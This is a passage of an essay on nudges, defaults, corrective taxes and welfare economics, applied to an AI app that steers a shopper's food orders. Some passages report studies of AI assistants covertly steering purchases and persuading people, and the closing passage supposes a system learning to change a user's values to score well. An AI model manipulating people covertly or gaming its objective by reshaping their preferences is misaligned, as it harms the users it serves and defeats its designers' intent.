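Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies that tried to change household behaviour, such as saving energy, recycling and driving less, without offering money. The average effect was 0.09 in the desired direction before correction and zero after it. Under the model, there is a 98% probability that the true average is exactly zero.

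That probability is less reliable than it seems because the model gave almost all its weight to the method that extends a line through small and large trials. When Hardaker and colleagues used only methods that estimate missing results, the data no longer favoured either answer. The 11 estimates they classed as nudges in the narrow sense, rather than information or appeals, held up better than most after correction, at 0.17, though the evidence that this differs from zero is weak.

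Studies of nudges that change how much effort a choice takes report larger effects than studies of reminders or information. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average effect size of 0.52 for effort and about 0.20 for memory and attention, without correcting for publication bias. Defaults are the extreme case of an effort nudge, because accepting one takes no effort. The larger effects of effort nudges matter for Sunstein's choice engines because a moderately paternalistic engine adds clicks to the options it rates badly.

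### Defaults and what happens to them over time

Even sceptics of nudges make an exception for defaults. Szaszi and colleagues name them as one of the few nudges that can be expected to have large and consistent effects, and a Data Colada post suggests that these effects may be so well known that researchers no longer bother to publish them. The size of the effect still varies a good deal. Among economists registering for a conference, 39% paid a fee to offset the carbon from their travel when they had to opt in, and 44% paid it when they had to opt out. That 5-point rise is far smaller than the 37-point rise in the pension study that Thaler and Sunstein cite.

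In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied saving after enrolment in nine American workplace pension plans, known as 401(k)s. They estimate that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by 0.6% of income, and that a second default, which raises contributions each year unless the employee objects, adds 0.3%. Earlier research had put the effect of automatic enrolment at 2.2%, according to the InvestmentNews article *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*. For someone who earns $60,000, the new estimate means an extra $360 saved a year instead of $1,320.

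Frequent job changes reduce the effect of automatic enrollment on savings. Employees sometimes leave before they have earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and many withdraw much of their savings when they go. Only 40% of employees whose contributions are set to rise each year accept the first increase, and more opt out later. According to the Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, introducing both defaults appeared to raise new employees' saving rate by 3.5% of income under optimistic assumptions, but the gain fell to 0.8% when the researchers used employees' actual behavior instead.

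About 40% of private-industry workers in the US are in plans with automatic enrolment, according to NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving*. A 2022 law requires most new 401(k) plans to use both of these defaults.

An AI that measured its success by pension enrolment would therefore badly overestimate its success. If it also had access to bank account and loan data, it could track money leaving the pension, but it might then also discourage withdrawals, some of which may be sensible responses to losing a job.

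The effects of other nudges also shrink over time. *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?* (Mehic, 2026) pooled 140 effects from 42 publications on environmental nudges and found an average of 0.30, using a model that does not itself correct for publication bias. The effects remained statistically significant up to 60 days, after which the results varied increasingly.

Nudges can also look more effective than they are because of what a trial counts. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used 123 trials with over 20 million people to study why results change on a larger scale. It points to how motivated people already were and to substitution, where a nudge moves an action elsewhere without producing more of it. If the app persuades the shopper to skip the pizza and she buys one from the corner shop instead, the app's data will still record a success.

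### Prices

Economists measure the response to prices by elasticity, the percentage change in purchases for each 1% change in price. If the elasticity for late-night pizza were -1, the 5% surcharge would reduce a hundred orders a year to about 95. That is comparable to the small effect of the average nudge in the government trials, which increased the desired behaviour by 8% relative to its starting level. But an operator can double the surcharge to get a larger effect, whereas sending a letter twice is unlikely to double its effect.

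The car research that Sunstein reviews also supports using prices, since buyers responded to the cost of petrol but not to better information. Hardaker and colleagues conclude that climate policy should rely more on incentives, but none of the studies they reanalysed included incentives, so their data show only that interventions without them are weak.

An experiment described on Data Colada tested messages and payment together. Researchers sent "no junk mail" stickers to 800 homes, and 22% of those that got no message put one up. This rose to 25% with a message about waste, 29% when the researchers also said they would come by to check, and 35% when they added a small gift. The order is what one would expect, but with about 200 homes in each group, the difference between 29% and 35% could easily be chance.

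### What AI changes

An AI could improve on these results by learning which nudge works on whom. Effects vary widely between trials, but most of that variation is between different nudges in different settings, so it isn't evidence that different people respond to different nudges. Reviewers have found no reliable pattern in where nudges succeed, so a steering system would have to run its own experiments.

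Detecting an effect as small as the nudge units' 1.4 points takes about 12,000 observations with the nudge and as many without it, by the usual statistical standards. An app with millions of customers could easily collect that many, but a single shopper who ordered every night would need more than 60 years to supply them. For effects of that size, the app would have to treat her as a member of a group of similar people. It could tailor its nudges to her alone only if she responded very strongly.

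Conversation may be a bigger change than tailored lists. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had people choose between two products after talking to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4, a model far weaker than today's. The researchers told the assistant to ask about each person's preferences and subtly favour one product, without lying.

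About 36% of participants would have switched their choice if the assistant had favoured the other product. The effect was about 45 percentage points among the roughly 39% who did not notice the steering and about 30 points among those who did, so telling customers that an assistant is steering them may not protect them much. The effect is far larger than any in the nudge units' record, but the results are hard to compare because the purchases were hypothetical and participants had only two products to consider.

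Studies from 2026 used stronger models but did not test purchases. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Because the donations were real, they are better evidence than hypothetical purchases that AI can get people to part with money. But donating to a cause after one conversation is different from changing what one eats every night.

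*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 participants. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by the equivalent of 21 points.

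Covert steering can still do harm, since the shopping assistant also steered covertly and had a large effect. One likely reason is that the assistant talked about the choice people were about to make, between products they had little reason to care about, while the political chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up and then argue against opinions people already held. If so, an AI that slants its advice could strongly influence which unfamiliar laptop the shopper buys, but would have more trouble influencing whether she buys the pizza, which she already knows she likes.

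## When a corrective price or nudge makes people better off

A price or a nudge can change behaviour a lot without making people better off. If the surcharge stops the shopper from ordering pizzas she would have been glad to have, it does more harm the more orders it prevents. To find out whether a price or a nudge helps, economists have to separate what a purchase is worth to a buyer from what makes her buy it.

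### A model of mistaken purchases

Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, describe each buyer with two numbers. What the product is really worth to her is v, and g (gamma in the paper) is how much she overrates it through inattention, poor information or weak self-control. She buys if v + g exceeds the price. A uniform tax raises the price equally for everyone, whereas a nudge changes what people are willing to pay by different amounts, and for some people not at all.

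The model's measure of a policy is total surplus, which is what the goods are really worth to their buyers minus what they cost to make. Tax payments cancel out because someone else receives the money.

Suppose a product costs $3 to make and sells for $3, and there are three possible buyers.

| Buyer | True value (v) | Error (g) | Willing to pay | Surplus from buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $5 | $0 | $5 | $2 |
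| Ben | $2 | $2.50 | $4.50 | -$1 |
| Cem | $4 | $0 | $4 | $1 |

All three buy, and total surplus is $2. It would be $3 if Ben didn't buy, but no uniform tax can achieve that, because Cem stops buying when the tax reaches $1 and Ben stops only when it reaches $1.50. At $1.50, only Ana buys, and total surplus is again $2. A tax equal to the average error, 83 cents, changes nobody's purchase.

A personal tax equal to each buyer's g works better. Ana and Cem still pay $3, Ben faces a price of $5.50 and doesn't buy, and total surplus rises to $3.

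A nudge might do as well or do harm. If a warning label lowers what Ben will pay by $2 and the others ignore it, the total also rises to $3. If Ben ignores the label and it frightens Cem instead, the total falls to $1. Sales drop from three to two in both cases, so the two labels would look equally good in a trial that counted only sales. Allcott and colleagues think the harmful case is realistic for sugary drinks. People who ignore their health may also ignore a health warning, while people who already worry about sugar may worry too much once they see the warning.

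Suppose instead that Ben's $2.50 is taste and not error, so the product is worth $4.50 to him. His choices look the same, but leaving him alone now gives a total surplus of $4.50, while the personal tax drives him away and reduces it to $3. A planner who can't tell the two cases apart gains $1 by taxing Ben if the $2.50 is an error and loses $1.50 if it is taste, so he should tax Ben only if he is more than 60% sure it is an error.

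Separating v from g therefore requires a value judgement. Ben's purchases show only that he will pay up to $4.50. Facts sometimes settle how much of that is error, such as when he has misread the size of the packet. But if he buys because he cares more about tonight than about tomorrow, calling the extra $2.50 an error makes a value judgement about how he should weigh the two. The mathematics works equally well whether or not the $2.50 is counted as error. Whether a system could ever know the right split is a separate problem.

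### Why the spread of errors matters

In a market with many buyers, the loss from mistakes grows roughly with the square of the error. If people overrate pizza twice as much, about twice as many of them order one they shouldn't, and the average bad order does twice the harm.

Suppose half the shoppers in a town overrate late-night pizza by 60 cents and the other half judge it correctly. The average error is 30 cents. After a 30-cent tax, the first half still buy as though they overrated pizza by 30 cents, and the second half buy as though they underrated it by 30 cents. The average squared error falls from 0.18 to 0.09, so the tax removes half the loss. If everyone had overrated pizza by 30 cents, the same tax would have removed all of it.

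The average squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance, which measures how much people's errors differ. A uniform tax can eliminate only the first part. A nudge can change both, and it increases the variance if it mostly moves the wrong people or moves people at random.

Where a good tax already exists, a nudge can therefore lower total surplus even if it only corrects mistakes. Suppose everyone overrates pizza by 30 cents and pays a 30-cent tax, so everyone buys the right amount. A new label then fully corrects the error for half of them. That half now pays a tax it doesn't need and buys too little, so total surplus falls. The government could cut the tax to 15 cents, but that would be too high for the people the label corrected and too low for the rest. In the model, once the tax is at its best level, a nudge's average effect on purchases no longer matters, and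 the nudge helps only if it brings people's errors closer together.

Sellers' market power also affects whether a nudge helps. A buyer who overrates a product by 30 cents and pays a 30-cent markup buys the right amount, because the two distortions cancel. If a nudge corrects only her error, she buys too little.

Nudges can also change prices. In the model, if buyers bear only 80% of any tax, a label that lowers what people will pay by 43 cents also lowers the price by about 9 cents, even for people who never look at the label. A nudge that makes a product more popular raises its price for everyone. The common defense of nudges, that they help people who make mistakes and hardly affect anyone else, is strictly true only where sellers compete fully and can supply more at the same cost.

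### Labels for cars and sugary drinks

Allcott and colleagues tested these ideas in two online experiments. In one, 1,267 American car owners imagined leasing either a saloon that does 23 miles per gallon or a similar one that does 30. The researchers asked participants what each car would be worth to them if fuel were free, then subtracted the fuel costs implied by how much they drove. If participants then said they would pay more or less than this figure, the researchers counted the difference as error. Participants earned more when their answers matched the calculated values.

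On average, people overvalued the less efficient car by $135 a year, and driving it would do another $50 of climate damage. Fuel-economy labels reduced what people would pay for it by an average of $59 a year, offsetting about a third of the problem. The labels lowered total surplus by an estimated 7 cents per car per year without a tax, and by $4.43 with the best possible tax, even though that average offset would make them a success by the usual test. Their effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of $174, and was not detectably larger for people who made bigger mistakes. If the labels had moved everyone by the same $59, they would have raised surplus by $4.36 without a tax.

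In the other experiment, 2,619 people chose between 12-packs of sugary drinks and sugar-free alternatives, and about a fifth of them received a pack they had chosen. A sugary pack was priced at about $4. The researchers estimated that people overvalued it by $2.56 on average and that it cost others $1.22 in health care. The labels lowered what people would pay by 43 cents. Without a tax, the labels raised surplus by 11 cents a pack, but with the best tax in place they lowered it by 7 cents.

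Graphic warnings, which show the diseases linked to sugar, had the largest average effect but seemed to do less good than plain nutrition facts. They affected people who said they "definitely" drink too many sugary drinks only about a third as much as everyone else. Participants said they would pay about $2 to have nutrition facts on a 12-pack and about $1 to avoid the graphic images.

These gains and losses are small and uncertain. The estimated link between the car labels' effects and people's mistakes is so imprecise that the labels could easily have done some good, and nobody actually leased a car. An anonymous evaluator for The Unjournal (2024) calls the general idea important but says the welfare losses may not be large. The experiments give a stronger reason to avoid judging labels by their average effect than to believe that labels do harm.

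The drinks experiment also shows how much the best tax depends on the split between v and g. To estimate error, the researchers gave people a nutrition quiz and asked whether they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. They assumed that someone free of error would know as much as a dietitian and would answer "not at all". People who know less about nutrition drink more sugary drinks, and the researchers attribute this to ignorance. But people who love sugary drinks may take less interest in nutrition. If the estimates are right, the best tax would be about $3.78 a pack, which would almost double the price, and two thirds of it would correct the estimated error.

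### Nudges against taxes in five markets

*The Value of Behavioral Policies* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2026) compares nudges with prices using 1,289 estimates from 610 studies. For each market, it calculates the price change that would have the same effect as the average nudge. For example, the average electricity nudge cut consumption by 4.75%. Since people use about 0.45% less electricity for each 1% rise in its price, the nudge had the same effect as a price rise of about 11%.

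They then assumed that nudges work only by removing mistakes. The average smoking nudge has the same effect as a tax of $2.25 a pack, so on this assumption smokers who are close to cutting down overvalue a pack by $2.25. They could combine this figure with estimates of the harm to other people to calculate the yearly gain from each policy, compared with a market with no tax and no nudge.

| Market | Price change equivalent to the average nudge | Yearly gain from the nudge | Yearly gain from the best tax or subsidy |
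|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 28% rise | $104 per smoker | $69 per smoker |
| Alcohol | 34% rise | $196 per drinker | $278 per drinker |
| Flu vaccination | 104% subsidy | $28 per person | $61 per person |
| Electricity | 11% rise | $104 per household | $744 per household |
| Water | 17% rise | $23 per household | $26 per household |

*Judging Nudging* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same team, compares nudges with taxes. A nudge that removed everyone's errors would eliminate the variation in those errors, which a uniform tax cannot do, but people would still ignore the harm they do to others, which a tax can correct. Such a nudge is therefore better than the best tax if the standard deviation of errors among buyers at the margin is larger than the average harm to others. For cigarettes, the paper estimates these at 83 cents and 68 cents a pack, so the nudge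 is better. For electricity, the damage from carbon emissions is far larger than the spread of errors, so the tax is much better.

Nudges look better than subsidies per dollar of public money. A dollar spent on flu-vaccine nudges produces about $62 of benefits, compared with $2.59 for a dollar of subsidy. But the subsidy does more good in total, because a government can scale it up.

The result for cigarettes depends on how much error nudges are assumed to remove. List and colleagues repeated the calculation with estimates from the car and drinks experiments, which were about 44% for energy and water and 17% for the three health markets. The tax then did more good than the nudge for cigarettes too. American cigarette taxes also already average $3.01 a pack, almost exactly the best level by their estimate. Adding a nudge now would lower welfare, for the same reason as the label in the town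 that already taxed its pizza.

The two research teams disagree about how nudges affect individuals. In the model used by List and colleagues, a nudge shrinks everyone's error by the same proportion, so it always reduces the spread of errors. The car and drinks experiments did not find this pattern. *Judging Nudging* acknowledges in a footnote that its estimates overstate the benefit if a nudge's effectiveness varies between people independently of their errors. It also uses variation between studies to infer variation between people, which is a weak substitute for observing the same person with and without a nudge.

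Publication bias may also inflate the nudge effects. List and colleagues say their rankings survive a correction for it, but when Hardaker and colleagues corrected for it, the average effect of climate nudges fell to zero. Most of these problems make nudges look better than they are, so the advantage of taxes over nudges for electricity is probably the most reliable result in the table, though its size depends on the assumed damage from carbon.

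### Asking people what a nudge is worth

Another way to value a nudge is to ask the people who receive it. *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2019) did this with home energy reports, which are letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. The trial covered 19,929 gas customers in New York State, about half of whom received up to four reports over one winter. Recipients then chose between another year of reports and cheques of various sizes. The utility carried out one of each recipient's choices, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

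The average household would pay about $2.80 for a second year of the energy reports, according to J-PAL's summary of the trial, *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*. One in five would pay at least $9, but 34% would rather not get the reports even for free. Households gave up money, time and comfort to save energy, and some people felt guilty. These costs came to about $2.10 per household. Net of these costs, the reports raised welfare by 77 cents per household, about a quarter of what a conventional evaluation would have found.

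If the shopper pays a 30-cent tax, someone else gets the 30 cents, but if a message makes her feel guilt as unpleasant as losing 30 cents, she is just as much worse off and nobody gains. In the trial, households reminded of the comparison with their neighbours were willing to pay 69 cents less for the reports.

Allcott and Kessler also built an algorithm to predict which households would produce the largest gains if sent the reports. Sending reports only to those households would double the total gain. In a 2016 draft of the paper, they considered letting people sign up instead, but concluded that too few would do so for this to work much better than sending reports to everyone who hadn't opted out.

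This is good evidence that a system can target nudges usefully, although twice 77 cents is still a small sum. The algorithm had an easier task than the grocery app would have, because it learned from what experienced recipients said the reports were worth to them, and nobody had to decide which of their habits were mistakes. But a household that misjudges the value of the reports will give the algorithm wrong information.

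### The case for personal corrective prices

Personal prices would be the ideal policy for a system that knew everyone's v and g, because they could correct both the average error and the spread, and could also charge for harm to others.

The two experiments give a rough idea of how much personal prices might add. In the model, the best uniform tax would gain about $10 per car per year, and a perfect personal tax would add up to $160 more. For drinks, the uniform tax would gain about $1 a pack and the personal tax would add only 11 cents, because people's estimated errors are more alike. The $160 figure is certainly too high, since some of the measured spread in errors comes from careless or inconsistent answers. Still, personal prices could be worth a lot for some products and hardly anything for others.

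A system that guesses badly would do worse than a uniform tax. If it confuses Ben with Cem and charges Cem the extra $2.50, total surplus falls to $1. A personal tax replaces each buyer's error with the system's error about her, so it helps only if the system's errors are smaller than the differences between people. A cautious system could start from the average charge and move only part of the way toward its estimate for each person.

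Even a perfect personal tax can leave the person who pays it worse off. Suppose a fourth buyer, Dee, has a v of $3.50 and a g of $2.50. The product is worth more to her than it costs to make, so she should buy it, and she does buy it at the taxed price of $5.50 because she is willing to pay $6. Total surplus is the same as without the tax, but Dee has paid $5.50 for something worth $3.50 to her, and the extra $2.50 has gone to someone else. If the tax is supposed to be for her good, the money should go back to her in a way that doesn't cancel the tax's effect, such as a deposit in her savings.

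### Resale, unequal treatment and scarcity

Buyers who face different prices can trade with each other. Cem could buy two units at $3 and sell one to Ben for $4. Cem makes a dollar and Ben thinks he has saved money, but total surplus is back to $2. Resale would be easy with cans of cola and harder with electricity or a hot pizza, although the shopper could ask her neighbour to order for her. To prevent resale, a system would have to limit how much people buy or monitor what they do with it. People might also learn to hide their mistakes. If complaining about last night's pizza raises the price of the next one, the shopper has a reason to stop complaining, and the system loses the information it depends on.

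Personal prices also treat people differently when they behave the same way at the till. Suppose Eve makes no error and would pay $4.50 because she loves the product. Ben would also pay $4.50, but he faces a price of $5.50 while she pays $3. The only reason for the difference is an estimate of what is going on in his mind, which he may dispute and can't easily check. If a system used the measures from the drinks experiment, people who scored badly on a nutrition quiz would pay more for the same cola.

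Prices also help people see how scarce things are. If a bad harvest raises the product's cost from $3 to $4.50, Cem sees the new price and stops buying, which leaves more for people like Ana who value it more. Accurate personal taxes would preserve this effect, because everyone's price would rise by $1.50. But when Ben's price goes from $5.50 to $7, he can't tell whether the product has become scarcer or the system has raised its estimate of his error. Comparing prices with Ana won't help unless he knows how the system adjusts hers.

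The app could show the cost and the correction on separate lines, which would restore most of this information. Ben would then see that any shop that left out the correction could sell him the product for $3. He would buy it there unless every seller had to apply the same charge or he had agreed to it.

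## Whether a system can know what a person really prefers

A personal surcharge helps Ben only if someone knows how much of his extra $2.50 is error and how much is taste. Libertarian paternalists need similar knowledge about everyone they steer, because they promise to make people better off by their own judgment. A shopper's orders can't show what she judges to be better, since the steering is supposed to correct those orders. Libertarian paternalists therefore appeal to her debiased preference, what she would supposedly choose if she were fully informed and free of bias and lapses of self-control.

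The claim that this serves her by her own standards depends on three premises:

- People have stable preferences beneath their errors.
- An outsider can find out what those preferences are.
- Acting on them respects the person who has them.

Even the phrase "as judged by themselves" is disputed. Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of it in *Nudge*, and that the book would have been less persuasive if they had kept to either one. Sunstein concedes some ambiguity and distinguishes three kinds of case. Some people know what they want and need help getting it, like a driver using a satnav. Others have a self-control problem, and others would be content with whatever a nudge gave them or come to prefer it because of the nudge. The argument for steering is strongest in the first case and weakest when the steering itself creates the preference.

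### Whether there is a preference beneath the errors

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists shouldn't assume people have consistent preferences beneath their inconsistent choices. They start with experiments in which choices depend on something that should not matter. In one, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and cash valued the mug at $3.12. In another, workers choosing free snacks for delivery a week later were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The inconsistency doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, or whether the mistake is choosing the healthy snack or the unhealthy one.

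Thaler and Sunstein's standard assumes that a perfect reasoner would settle such questions. Infante and colleagues test this by imagining Joe, an ordinary man in a cafeteria who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the information there is. SuperReasoner knows how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. But he may know no way to calculate how much health should count against enjoyment, and so may conclude that neither option is better overall. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it.

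In that case, removing all of Joe's errors has not revealed a preference. If a rational person had to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, perhaps arbitrarily, and there would be no reason to say that Joe had it all along. Even the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends correcting preferences in this way, does not think sound reasoning always produces a complete ranking.

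Infante and colleagues reject the idea that everyone has what they call an "inner rational agent", a perfectly rational self trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology. It is strange for behavioural economists to assume that such an agent exists, because their field began with the discovery that people do not reason like the agents in economic models.

People can become more consistent by thinking, but they may be creating a preference rather than discovering one. Infante and colleagues illustrate this with the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Suppose winning nothing is worth 0 to them, $500,000 is worth 1, and $2.5 million is worth x. Under the standard theory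 of rational choice, the first choice means that 1 is more than 0.89 + 0.1x, so x is less than 1.1. The second means that 0.1x is more than 0.11, so x is more than 1.1, and no value of x fits both choices.

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose own theory rules out this pattern, admitted that he had made both choices. He recast the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets, considered only the tickets on which the gambles differed, and decided that he should have preferred the 11% chance. Infante and colleagues don't object to his reasoning this way, but they see no reason to think it led him to the one correct answer. An AI assistant could help the shopper work through her inconsistencies in a similar way, and she might be grateful. But the preferences she ended up with would depend partly on the questions it asked.

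Sunstein (2021), in *'Come on, man!' On errors, choice, and Hayekian behavioral economics*, replies that things are usually simpler. Someone who buys an apple thinking it is an orange has made an error, as has someone who buys a car for safety features it doesn't have, and we can see this without a theory of hidden preferences. He is right about these cases, and Infante and colleagues make a similar concession about household energy. If two suppliers sell the same product, a customer who picks the more expensive one has made a mistake. A steering system that corrected only errors of this kind could do a lot of good. But the shopper isn't making this kind of error, because she knows what pizza is, what it costs and how she will feel at seven in the morning.

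Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends correcting preferences on different grounds. He argues that the rationality that matters is structural (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural (how she reasons), so correcting preferences requires no inner rational agent. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but more than one set of preferences can fit together. Savage could have become just as consistent by keeping his choice of the 10% chance and reversing his choice of the certain $500,000.

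### Judging welfare without a hidden self

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid relying on hidden preferences. Roughly, they rank option x above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose the shopper never chooses tinned sardines when she can have pizza or lentils. Then pizza and lentils both rank above sardines. But if she chooses lentils over pizza at noon and pizza over lentils at 10:30 p.m., the method does not rank those two.

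This standard never overrules a person's choices, which is its main attraction, but it also leaves a steering system with little to do. If the shopper never chooses sardines when lentils are available, nobody needs to steer her toward lentils. Where her choices conflict, the standard provides no basis for steering her.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest setting aside choices a person makes when something impairs her attention, her understanding or her ability to do what she intends. But people who disagree about which choices are mistakes can also disagree about which ones to set aside. If the app ignores the late-night orders because she was tired, lentils rank above pizza. If it ignores the noon orders because she wasn't hungry and couldn't imagine how hungry she would be later, pizza ranks above lentils.

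Sugden's more radical solution is to stop judging markets by preferences. *Taking psychology seriously*, a response to his 2018 book, summarises his view as the claim that more opportunity is in each person's interest, whether or not her choices are consistent. By this standard, cutting the price of lentils from $2.00 to $1.80 is good for the shopper because she can still buy everything she could before. Raising the price of pizza to $6.30 takes away her opportunity to buy it for $6.00, even if it helps her sleep. Infante and colleagues suggest that the standard looks more natural if economists see themselves as advising citizens rather than a benevolent planner. Citizens might want officials to respect their choices even when they know those choices vary with the context.

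The standard is of limited use in guiding a steering system. If an app raises the price of pizza and lowers the price of lentils, the shopper's opportunities are neither clearly greater nor clearly smaller than before. Moving lentils to the top of the screen doesn't change her opportunities at all, so the standard can't be used to judge most nudges.

The economist Christian Schubert objects to Sugden's standard on the grounds that people may want to restrict their future choices in order to develop as individuals. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden answers that the standard is compatible with self-development and that such wishes are less common than Schubert thinks. But a shopper who tells her own AI agent to charge her extra at night has such a wish, and it would be odd to say the agent harms her by obeying.

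### What an outsider would have to know

Even if people have stable preferences, a planner still has to find them. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could not match a market because the knowledge they needed was scattered among all the people in it. Experts might collect the best scientific knowledge, but they would lack what he called "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A workshop owner, for example, has a rough sense of how far she can speed up production before her workers' morale suffers. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it without being able to explain it. Prices let others respond to what the owner knows without anyone having to collect it.

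Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, extend this objection to planners who want to correct people's choices. They set out what such a planner would need to know, and Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, add to the list in a reply to Sunstein. Applied to the pizza surcharge, it includes:

- what the shopper would want if she made no errors;
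- how large her error is;
- what she already does to control herself, alone or with help from friends;
- how her various errors interact;
- what else she will do differently if pizza costs more;
- whether she will make less effort to control herself once the app does it for her;
- how all of this differs from one customer to the next.

Some of these facts are easy to misread. A woman whose diet allows dessert at weekends may seem to keep breaking it when she is following it. Errors can also cancel out. Someone who cares too little about future rewards will make too little effort, but if she also overestimates those rewards, she may make about the right amount. Correcting only the overestimate would then make her worse off.

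People err in opposite directions. In a study that Rizzo and Whitman cite, 29% of participants gave too much weight to the present when choosing between sums of money, and 37% gave too much weight to the future. For healthy food, the figures were 15% and 7%. A system that assumed everyone was too impatient with money would make things worse for more than a third of these people. Rizzo and Whitman expect planners who lack such information to substitute their own preferences.

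Sugden (2021), in *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics?*, explains why Hayek's problem is nearly the opposite of the one that interests behavioural economists. Hayek thought a planner might be unable to understand a person's rational actions, whereas behavioural economists think a person might act irrationally in a way that the planner understands and she does not.

The dispute over car buyers shows that it can be hard to tell which of these is happening. In 2012, two carmakers admitted overstating the fuel economy of some models, and the prices of those models fell by much less than the extra fuel would cost. Gillingham and colleagues concluded from this that buyers undervalue fuel costs. Sugden suggests that buyers may have relied on their own experience of similar cars or on what friends told them, or may have reasonably distrusted official ratings. Sunstein calls this an "explainawaytion",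 the economist Matthew Rabin's word for clever attempts to explain away evidence of error, and says that someone might want to test it.

### Whether an AI could know better

An AI with access to drivers' mileage and fuel receipts could help check whether buyers had good reason to ignore the official figures. More generally, AI might weaken the argument that outsiders know too little to help. Sunstein (2021), in *Hayekian behavioral economics*, interprets Hayek and the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill as defending freedom of choice largely because the chooser knows best. Mill thought ordinary people know far more about their own situation than anyone else can, and that outsiders who overrule them rely on "general presumptions" that may not fit the case. Hayek wrote that if there were omniscient men, there would be "little case for liberty".

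In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein returns to this argument from knowledge to defend choice engines. Brendan McCord reconstructs his reasoning in the Cosmos Institute's reply. If people should choose for themselves because they know best, the case for leaving them alone weakens once an AI knows more than they do about their biases, the gaps in their information and what they will want next year. Sunstein still wants people to keep a high degree of freedom to choose because they care about different things, and in 2021 he rejected Hayek's remark about omniscient men.

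Sunstein infers what people want from what they choose when they are consistent, informed, choosing actively, free of biases such as impatience, and paying attention to everything relevant. An app might find such choices in the shopper's own records, perhaps on Sunday afternoons when she plans her meals for the week. Rizzo and Whitman complain that Sunstein keeps asking his readers to imagine that someone has solved the knowledge problem. With an app that has years of orders, complaints and sleep data, he would have to assume less.

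More data would answer the objection that people differ better than it would answer the others. Rizzo and Whitman assume that a planner must impose the same taxes and nudges on everyone, but a steering system would not have to. It could also recognise that someone eats dessert only at weekends. People show some of their tacit knowledge in what they do, so the system could learn from it even if they can't explain it. The system would have more trouble measuring the size of one shopper's error, because she places too few orders to reveal small effects.

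Data are also less useful when the shopper's circumstances have just changed. If her sister has turned up after a terrible week, pizza may be the right choice that evening. The shopper can tell the app this in a sentence, but the system is then relying on her local knowledge, much as Hayek would have expected. McCord adds that some knowledge exists only once people have faced a choice and lived with the result, so nobody could have collected it beforehand.

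No amount of data would answer the objection of Infante and colleagues. A perfect record of the shopper's thoughts at 10:30 p.m. and at seven the next morning would show that she wanted the pizza and later regretted it, but not which judgement the app should follow. Choosing between them takes a value judgement, as it did with Ben.

Knowing the shopper's preferences better would not prove that acting on them respects her either. In his reply to Sugden, Sunstein says that the final criterion is human welfare, "not respect for choices". In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) argues that regulators should presume in favour of informed and unbiased choices, but may set the presumption aside if people's chosen ends make their lives go worse. This is a defensible view of what regulators should do, but it abandons "as judged by themselves" in the cases where that phrase matters most,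 because a system could find that the shopper would want late-night pizza even without bias and still overrule her. She may also prefer that nobody manage her dinners, and a system that managed them would be ignoring that preference even if it got all her tastes in food right.

### When steering changes what people want

The most natural reply to these doubts is to ask people afterwards. Suppose the shopper has paid the surcharge for six months, sleeps better and says she is glad of it. Her approval is good evidence that she had a debiased preference all along if she was already complaining about her late-night orders before the app did anything, but much weaker evidence if the steering produced that approval.

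Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's own example. Mary's default health plan is cheap but limited, and she likes it and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world, her default is a more expensive plan with better coverage, and she likes that one too. Either default makes her better off by her own judgment, so her approval can't help anyone choose between them.

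A steering system could face this problem all the time, because it learns from how people respond. Suppose its goal is to reduce regret about food. It can succeed by selling the shopper meals she won't regret, or by gradually changing her so that she doesn't regret the meals it sells. The second could happen even if the designers meant well, because it is very hard to specify in advance which changes to a person's values are acceptable. If they get this wrong and train the system to improve results over many months, it may learn to change her values because that is the easiest way to score well.

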